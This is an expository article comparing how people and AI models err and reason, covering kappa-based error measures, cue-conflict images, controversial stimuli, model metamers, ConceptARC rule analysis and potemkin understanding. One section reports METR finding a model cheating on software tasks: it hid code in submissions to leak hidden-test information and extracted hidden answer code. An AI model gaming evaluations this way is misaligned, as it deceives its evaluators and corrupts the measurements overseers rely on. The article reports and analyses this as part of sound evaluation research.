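Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person mistakes a bear for a cat and a model mistakes it for a book, kappa counts this as agreement. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compares this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who miss the same question may have little in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding.

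*Misclassification agreement* uses only the inputs that both systems get wrong. It applies the kappa formula to the categories the systems chose. Observed agreement is the share of these inputs on which both chose the same wrong category. Expected agreement is calculated by multiplying the two systems' rates of choosing each category and adding up the products.

The person and model in the example both misclassify the same 15 images. Suppose each answered "dog" for five of those images, "cat" for five and "bear" for five, and they gave the same answer on nine. Observed agreement is 9/15 = 0.60. Expected agreement is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 0.33, so misclassification agreement is 0.27/0.67, or 0.40. With so few images, one more matching answer would raise misclassification agreement by about 0.1, so the measure is reliable only when there are many shared errors.

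Xu and colleagues found many pairs of systems that scored high on one measure and low on the other. Pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement came mostly from heavily distorted pictures, on which both systems had low accuracy. The two systems failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. The opposite pattern appeared mainly in pairs with high accuracy. On a set of difficult natural photographs, misclassification agreement and a comparison of the networks' internal activity both separated a network called Inception from the other convolutional networks. Error consistency showed this difference less clearly.

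Both measures require the two systems to answer the same inputs. *Class-level error divergence*, which the 2024 paper calls a distance, does not. For each true category, it compares how the two systems' errors are distributed among the wrong categories. If half of a person's errors on bears are "cat" and half are "dog", while all of a model's are "cat", their distributions partly overlap. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is about 0.31. The full measure adds up these values across categories, giving more weight to categories with more errors. (It also adds a small count to every cell, so that a mistake nobody happened to make does not count as impossible.)

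A researcher needs only a table of true and chosen categories to calculate this divergence, and the table can come from an old experiment. But the divergence doesn't show whether two systems fail on the same images. If a person and a model each mistake ten bears for cats, their divergence on bears is 0 even if they got entirely different bears wrong.

### Ranking distortions by how hard they are for people

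Results from different kinds of image distortion are also hard to combine, because the distortions share no common scale of difficulty. A blur setting of 5, for example, has no obvious counterpart on a scale of contrast. Machine learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike a system's training data, but this definition is hard to apply to people because nobody has a list of everything a person has seen. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead define OOD for people by how much a distortion lowers their accuracy.

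They used data from the 2021 study, covering 65 conditions, each a particular strength of a particular distortion. To calculate a condition's OOD score, they first convert each person's accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score is

(average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

On the converted scale, people averaged 2.14 on undistorted pictures, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowered everyone's accuracy to 75% would therefore score about −3.7, and one that lowered it to 50% about −7.6.

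A statistical model that looks for clusters found four in these scores:

| Regime | People's accuracy | Model families closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Too few errors for a useful ranking |
| Near-OOD | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Much lower, but above chance | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
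| Extreme-OOD | At chance | Excluded from the ranking |

People's errors depended more on difficulty than on the type of distortion. Measured by class-level error divergence, their mistakes on two equally difficult distortions tended to be more alike than their mistakes on mild and severe versions of the same distortion. Earlier studies averaged over all strengths of a distortion, which can hide changes in how people fail.

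The ranking covers 31 models. The vision-language models had learned from pictures together with text, as CLIP does. For each condition, Xu and colleagues averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people and divided the result by the corresponding human-human baseline. Convolutional networks and vision transformers swapped order between the near and far regimes, so neither family is more human-like in both. The study's introduction gives this order the wrong way round, but its abstract and results agree with the table. On mildly distorted pictures, vision transformers agreed least with people even though they were often more accurate than convolutional networks, which is further evidence that a more accurate model is not always more human-like.

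On the combined score, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. On some mild distortions, several models came close to that level on misclassification agreement, so models sometimes give the same wrong answers as people. At very low contrast, people strongly agreed on which pictures they could not recognise but hardly at all on what they mistook them for.

The OOD score holds constant how hard the pictures are for people, but not for models. If a severe blur lowers a convolutional network's accuracy much more than a person's, the difference in accuracy limits how high their kappa can be, which may explain part of that family's low kappa in the far regime. The families also differ in both training and design, and the study does not separate the effects of the two. Its models are image classifiers and fairly early vision-language models, so we can't tell from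 the results whether current chatbots that read images would also fall short of the baseline.

### Shared errors without a shared strategy

High agreement can arise because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose half the pictures in a test are clear and half are so blurred that each system gets 50% of them right, with independent errors. Both systems get every clear picture right, so each has an accuracy of 75%. They agree on all the clear pictures and half the blurred ones, so observed agreement is 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and kappa is 0.125/0.375, or 0.33. This matches the value for pairs of people in the 2020 experiment, although the two systems may have nothing in common except that blur makes both less accurate.

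Matching wrong answers are stronger evidence, but they have the same weakness. A badly blurred photo of a wolf may look like a dog to any system that can recognise dogs, whatever strategy it uses. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. The human-human baseline helps somewhat, because people face the same hard inputs. If a model agrees with people much less than they agree with each other on those inputs, difficulty alone cannot explain how much people agree.

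At the other extreme, kappa becomes uninformative when a system hardly ever fails. If the model in the worked example had got all 200 images right, observed and expected agreement would both have been 0.80, and kappa would have been 0. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 whenever one system is perfect and the other is not. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined.

Kappa is also unreliable when accuracy is just below 100%. If a person and a model each get two of the 200 images wrong, kappa is about −0.01 if they share neither error, 0.49 if they share one and 1 if they share both, so a single image can change the conclusion. Researchers avoid this by distorting the images to make the task harder, but the results are then weaker evidence about the rare errors that an accurate model makes on clear images.

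## Test inputs that separate one strategy from another

Suppose a language has two names, one verb and exactly four sentences: Ann sees Bill, Bill sees Ann, Ann sees Ann, and Bill sees Bill. One speaker has memorised the four sentences as a list, and another has learned that either name can go on either side of the verb. Goodale and Mascarenhas use a toy language like this to show that a list and a rule can produce the same behaviour. No test that uses only these four sentences can distinguish the two speakers. Adding a third name can, because the rule then gives nine sentences while the list still gives four.

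Researchers apply the same logic to models by building inputs on which two strategies must give different answers, then checking which answer a system gives. In the cat and dog example, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same animal in ordinary pictures, but a picture with a cat's outline and a dog's fur would show which cue someone was following. Such inputs also help with very accurate systems, which make too few errors on ordinary inputs for kappa to be informative.

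### Pictures with conflicting cues

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures of this kind. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so a network's later answers could not be due to failing to recognise the original object or texture. They then combined the pictures using a style-transfer algorithm, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

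Ten people and the four networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The measure of shape bias was

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. An answer such as "bear" counts as neither, so a system can have a strong shape bias and still fail to recognise many of the pictures. Of the answers that counted, people gave the shape answer 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

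The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have no texture, but they had never trained on such pictures and might have done badly only because the pictures were unfamiliar. The answer "elephant" is more informative because it shows which cue the network followed.

All four networks had trained on ImageNet, where a network can do well without learning shape. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show how the parts of an object fit together. It still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph in ImageNet the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When they trained the small-patch network on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10%.

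A standard ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures gave the shape answer 81% of the time, up from 22%. Its architecture had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come from the training data. The retrained network also handled most kinds of distortion better, although blur affected it more than before.

The size of the bias depends partly on how the conflicting pictures are made. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers simply filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture. The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so current models may score differently. *CounterCount* showed that recent models that take both images and text still have trouble with another kind of cue conflict, in pictures such as the four-eared rabbit. But knowing how many ears a rabbit should have is a different cue from texture, so a model could fail that test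 and still recognise objects by their shape.

### Images that make two models disagree

To make a cue-conflict picture, a researcher first has to guess which cues matter. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid this by letting a program search for images on which two models disagree. Suppose the program wants model A to detect a 7 and model B to detect a 3. It gives each image the score

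min{P<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − P<sub>A</sub>(3), P<sub>B</sub>(3), 1 − P<sub>B</sub>(7)},

where P<sub>A</sub>(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.20 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the score is 0.80. Because the score is the smallest term, it is high only when both models are confident and disagree. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the score.

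People then judge the result. Because the two models disagree, at least one must differ from people's judgment, so nobody needs to decide the right answer beforehand.

The researchers compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of models) and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, people rated how likely it was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers correlated these ratings with the models' probabilities, with these results for three of the models:

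| Model | Error rate on ordinary digits | Correlation with people, ordinary digits | Correlation with people, controversial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule Network | 0.24% | 0.921 | 0.439 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.919 | 0.434 |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 1.00% | 0.779 | 0.671 |

The first two models learn only to assign labels to images. Analysis by Synthesis learns what images of each digit look like, then estimates how probable a new image is as an example of each. It was less accurate and less human-like than the others on ordinary digits but much more human-like on the controversial ones.

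All the correlations are lower on the controversial images, as expected, because the program chose them to make models disagree. The change in ranking is more informative. Images made to divide two label-only models often looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. When one of the two models was Analysis by Synthesis, the image usually looked like the digit that model detected.

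A second experiment used small photographs of objects. A version of VGG-16 matched people best on ordinary photographs, with a correlation of 0.894, but its correlation fell to 0.166 on controversial images. The model that matched people best on controversial images had learned both to label images and to estimate how probable they were, and its correlation was 0.351. In both experiments, other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

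The method also works for text. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, then compared their choices with the probabilities nine language models assigned to the sentences. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly favoured the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. On pairs chosen or constructed to make two models disagree, the differences were large, and some of the weaker models did worse than chance.

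GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted people's choices best, but it assigned a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. Roche is a video game character, and GPT-2 may have trained on more text about him than those ten people had ever read, in which case the disagreement would reflect a difference in knowledge rather than strategy.

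Another example is harder to explain this way. GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" above "You can reach his stories on an instant", and again all ten people disagreed. Much larger models have since replaced GPT-2, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows that testing on random sentences can miss differences even between very different kinds of model.

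### Inputs that a model treats as the same

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make metamers for neural networks. They put a natural image, say of a dog, into a network and record the activity at one stage of processing. They then adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. In the networks they used, each stage receives input only from earlier ones, so the activity at later stages is nearly the same too, and the network still answers "dog".

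If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also recognise the new image as a dog. The researchers didn't require people to find it identical to the original, because a network trained only to name objects has no reason to keep every detail that a person can see.

People sorted natural images and metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages fairly well, but did hardly better than chance (about 6%) on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Networks that had learned from unlabelled images also produced unrecognisable metamers, so the problem isn't specific to training with labels.

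Metamers show that a network ignores something people need in order to recognise an object. Adversarial examples involve a different mismatch, in which changes too small for people to notice change the network's answer. Fixing one mismatch may therefore leave another in place. Networks trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that people recognised these networks' metamers no better than those of standard networks.

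Training on adversarial examples with the correct labels made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though people still couldn't fully recognise those from late stages. Training on random changes of the same size did not help. Among networks trained on adversarial examples, those that resisted such examples better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so some other effect of the training must make the metamers easier to recognise.

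Other networks also had trouble with the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that each network discards more information than the task requires, and does so in its own way. So although networks agree closely with one another on which pictures they get wrong, two networks that fail on the same pictures can still ignore different information.

Metamers are better evidence about a network's strategy than about how often it will fail. People are unlikely to photograph something that looks like random noise, so metamers do not show which ordinary pictures the network will misread.

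### Altered language and reasoning tasks

Researchers can alter a written problem without changing its answer, for example by rewording it. They can also change an assumption so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A system that works through the problem should handle both changes, but one that relies on familiar wording may fail when the problem is reworded or overlook the changed assumption.

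Like the altered riddles and the Monty Hall variant in which the contestant should stay, some tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe) check whether a system notices a changed assumption. In a standard test, someone sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the system must say what that person thinks is inside. Making the container transparent changes the answer, because the person can see the contents. Song and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests but still fail after simple changes. Newer models may do better.

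Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested how rewording affects six models' accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the key subjects instead of naming them. For example, the indirect version of a question about Napoleon might mention only "the emperor defeated at Waterloo". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the originals to 68.8% on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 59%.

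This is weak evidence that models rely on familiar wording. The indirect versions change the reasoning as well as the wording, because the reader first has to work out who the emperor is. The paraphrases are a cleaner test, but GPT-4o may have made some questions harder or changed their answers by mistake, and GPT-4o's own accuracy on the paraphrases rose by about nine points. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the average drop on the indirect versions, 7.0 points in its results by model and 11.5 points in its results by subject. These averages should be nearly equal because each subject contributed about 17 questions.

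A test can also change the rules of the task. Lake and Baroni's main tests of their network used artificial languages that differed in their words and colours but shared three rules: swap two parts, repeat a disc three times, and put one disc on either side of another. Good results on these languages can't show that the network could learn other rules equally well. Goodale and Mascarenhas found the failures described earlier by varying the rules. The network also behaved unsystematically when they changed details that should not matter, such as which arbitrary symbols the language used.

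### Making the comparison fair

People and models can behave differently even when they use the same strategy. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to this problem. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as the behaviour we observe when a system uses it. Someone who knows how to add may still get a sum wrong in a noisy room. If either the model or the people are tested under worse conditions, their scores may differ even though their abilities are similar.

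A fair comparison therefore keeps several things as equal as possible:

- **Time to process the input.** The networks in the texture study handled each picture in a single pass. To make the conditions more similar, Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture to people for a fifth of a second and then displayed noise to interrupt further processing.
- **Possible answers.** A model that must choose one of ten digits will find a digit in random noise. In the study of controversial digits, both people and models could give every digit a low probability.
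- **Instructions.** In a pilot for the experiment with object photographs, some people reported no objects at all in unnatural images. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one object, which made the people's task more like the models'.
- **Demands unrelated to the ability.** *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that such demands can hide what a model is able to do. For example, a small model may assign sensible probabilities to two sentences but misunderstand a question about which is more likely.
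- **Relevant knowledge.** A program that detects pedestrians may know nothing about street signs, but a driver can't set aside what they know about signs and streets. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives this example and also points out that people tire over many trials, while programs don't.

The human results used for comparison should also come from testing real people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises researchers for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In the riddle study, for example, the models did better than people on the genuine riddles, and researchers would have missed this if they had assumed that people would solve nearly all of them.

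The shape and texture result meets these standards well. People and networks chose between the same categories for the same pictures, and the instructions mentioned neither cue. When Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore shape and choose the texture category, those people still showed a substantial preference for shape. It is hard to believe that people would call the cat an elephant after a longer look, even if a quick glance favours outlines over fine detail.

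Retraining made ResNet-50 rely mostly on shape, so the result describes what the networks had learned rather than the limits of what they could learn. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly warn against overgeneralising in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. Their experiments indicate that some visual reasoning tasks may not require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, although earlier work had suggested that they did.

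Unequal conditions are even less likely to explain the metamer result. If a natural image and its metamer produce the same activity at a late stage, the rest of the network cannot tell them apart, even with better instructions or a different set of answers. People also saw the natural images in the same experiment and recognised them far more often than the late-stage metamers.

The ranking of the digit models is somewhat less secure because most of them had trained only on digits, while people have seen many other things. One model had also trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of natural photographs, and it still detected digits in images that people could not read. But its training was far less varied than what a person sees, so the experiment doesn't rule out that broader training would help.

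The evidence from altered language tasks is mixed. In the riddle study, people and models had opposite weaknesses, which a general disadvantage for one side would not easily explain. An extended reasoning mode might have reduced the difference, though. In *CounterCount*, reasoning before answering helped only slightly, so too little time to reason probably isn't the main cause of the errors there.

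The MMLU result is not evidence that models differ from people, because no people took the test. People might also have lost points if the questions no longer named their subjects. DeepSeek-R1's score may not even reflect its knowledge. The model, which was trained to reason through problems, got 29.2% of the original questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in how they prompted the model or read its answers seems at least as likely.

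## Comparing the rules that people and models give for their answers

Researchers can also ask people and models to write down the rule behind each answer, which can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is right, so a teacher who sees only the answer will mark it correct. If the teacher asks for the method, she will see the mistake and can predict that the same pupil will incorrectly simplify 26/63 to 2/3.

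### A puzzle with two rules

ConceptARC is a collection of grid puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC groups its puzzles under 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids each. Models usually receive the grids as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for ten colours. The digits are arbitrary labels, so their numerical size shouldn't matter.

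In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, quote a person who gave exactly that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different one: find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. These invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

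| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 3 5 8 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |

In 2 4 7, every digit occurs once, and the second smallest is in the middle only because the digits are in ascending order. In 3 3 5 8 8, the middle digit is the only one that occurs once. The rules give different answers for 4 2 7, where the digits are out of order. Claude's answer to the real puzzle was correct, so it would have received full credit on a test that scored only the output.

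### How often models gave the intended rule

Beger and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a rule and an output grid on each of the 480 tests. The human answers came from unpublished data behind the original ConceptARC study. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle was designed around. An unintended rule fits all the examples but misses the concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

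The models' answers to another puzzle illustrate all three. The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This fits the examples but differs from the intended rule, so the researchers classed it as unintended. The rule o3 proposed, deleting all the smallest objects, does not fit the examples.

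Classifying the rules is partly subjective. Four annotators independently classified 192 of them and agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

The results below are for text input, with models allowed to run Python code. The last four columns cover only correct grids.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
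| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

The figure for people is probably too low, because the total includes rules that nobody could classify. Excluding those raises it to 8.9%. A vague or missing description is not evidence of a shortcut, so it seems unlikely that people used one in every unclassified case, but if they had, they would have been about level with o3 and Gemini. The data are also incomplete because the original study did not collect people's rules for wrong grids.

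Many of the unintended rules used the numerical values of the digits. Others replaced a concept with something that usually goes along with it. In one puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by picking the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so even testing more grids of the same kind might not have exposed it.

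The study's percentages imply that o3 answered wrongly about 45% of the time when it gave an unintended rule and about 4% of the time when it gave the intended one. Someone who knew the intended rule could therefore have read o3's rules to see which answers to distrust.

These classes describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tests, without Python, its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54–56% of those tests.

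### Pictures instead of digits

People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not have used the digits. They might have taken some of the same shortcuts if they had seen text, but nobody has tested this. The comparison is fairer when the models get pictures too. In that case, 30% of o3's correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the digits alone don't explain its difference from people. The comparison is still imperfect, because o3 could use Python to analyse the picture, and a misread picture can lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut. Claude and Gemini solved too few picture puzzles for a useful comparison.

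All three models did much worse with pictures, but they often found the right rule anyway:

| Picture input, with Python | Grids correct | Intended rule, whether or not the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore overstates how often the models find the intended concept when tasks are given as text, and understates it when they are given as pictures.

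### Evidence from newer models

All three models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the hand classification on their successors. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each concept, each with ten test grids, and tested eight open-weight reasoning models. They did not ask the models for rules, so their results can't confirm or refute the finding about unintended rules.

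The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the tests. It got at least one test right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%. Shortcuts could produce this pattern, but so could mistakes in applying the correct rule. A model that had the correct rule for every puzzle and applied it correctly 90% of the time would get all ten tests right on only about 35% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on these puzzles. It solved 17.6% of the tests with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. Extra examples rule out some shortcuts, but they also give the network more to learn from, so the improvement doesn't show how much shortcuts contributed to the lower score.

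In a more direct but preliminary test of the digits' role, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the original ARC puzzles and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%, and on a harder set of puzzles from about 23% to 15%. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so the model must depend on the usual format to some extent. It may have learned shortcuts based on the digits, or it may read a familiar format more reliably.

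### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the word, it correctly answered that it didn't rhyme. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

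Their argument concerns what exams can show. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. People hold only some of the possible interpretations. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus in a consistent way. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that

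if a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f* everywhere.

Keystone questions are a set that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept being tested. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. Passing such an exam shows that a model understands the concept if models can interpret it only in the ways people can. An exam designed around human misunderstandings may fail to detect other kinds.

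Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still went wrong 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. It also misclassified about 28% of examples. The researchers report this last rate as 55% because they doubled it so that guessing would score 100%.

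The researchers attribute these failures partly to incoherence, which they tested by asking each model to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so this inconsistency can't fully explain the failures.

The main objection is that nobody gave people the same tasks. This matters because the paper's argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Many people can define iambic pentameter but would struggle to write a line of it. The paper says only that the failures include some that a person who understood the concept would not make. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the lack of a human baseline, although its author guesses that people would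 fail less often than the models and accepts the results as some evidence of poor generalisation. The post also halves all three rates, but the paper says it doubled only the classification rate.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to ARC puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, create a valid pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The five models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21–58%. Some of this drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time.

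The study also reports that when a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. There was some agreement only because the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and some such programs still fail on other grids. How often a model with a correct program went wrong elsewhere is more informative. Based on the study's counts, this happened on about 7% of the pairs it judged, 16% of the pairs it created and 10% of the inputs it worked out. These rates are far lower than those in the 2025 study, but the tasks are too different to show that models have improved. Each test took place in a new conversation, so a model may have inferred a different rule each time.

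The models had particular trouble recognising people's mistakes. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids that people had made or designed, but at most about 3% of any type that a program had generated. People's wrong grids are probably subtler, since they often come from a rule close to the right one, but a model checking a person's work would have to catch these errors.

### Scoring answers that break the rules

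On longer tasks, a model may reach the required result by a method that the task forbids. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same setup.

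METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR scores the cheating:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
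| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get the result by any means, which is a different ability from writing the software. Other benchmark results led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

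The cheating rate may also depend on the prompts and on how the tasks are worded. The evaluation gives no cheating rate for people, so it doesn't show whether this behaviour is unlike a person's. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

METR could examine what GPT-5.6 Sol did during a task, but the ConceptARC comparison relies on models' and people's written descriptions of their methods, which may not match the methods they used.

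Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model, with both text and pictures. This shows that the rules are not arbitrary, but it can't show that the models used them. In the middle-colour puzzle, for example, the intended rule and Claude's rule give the same answer. A model also writes its rule after a period of reasoning, and the rule may omit or misdescribe that reasoning, as some studies of models' internal activity have found.

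People's accounts have the same weakness. Native English speakers say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few could state the rule they follow, and some would invent one. The ConceptARC study collected rules from people only for puzzles they had solved correctly. Someone who saw the answer at a glance might have explained it with the most natural concept, even if they had relied on a different cue. This would make people's methods look closer to the intended ones than they were.

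Writing style may also exaggerate the difference. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. But a model that writes about a "connected non-zero color component" may be describing an object in a programmer's vocabulary. Claude's rule about the second smallest digit is harder to explain as a difference in wording, because it gives different answers from the intended rule.

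The best check is again an input for which the stated rule and the intended rule give different answers, such as the row 4 2 7 in Claude's case. Researchers can now generate many such inputs, since both *PotARCin* and *ConceptARC at Scale* use programs that produce new grids for the same puzzle. If a stated rule correctly predicts a model's answers to these inputs, it would help people foresee the model's failures, even if the model reaches those answers another way.

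## Looking inside a model for the strategy it used

A model's account of how it reached an answer may be wrong, so researchers also examine the computation itself. They use three main methods. Attribution maps score how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. Representational similarity analysis compares the items a model treats as alike with the items people find alike. Circuit analysis traces the steps inside a model that turn an input into an answer.

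### Attribution maps

To make an attribution map, a researcher needs a model, an input and an answer to explain. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's score for an answer such as "horse". It works backwards through the model, dividing the score among the units that produced it, until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the original score:

R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>d</sub> = f(x),

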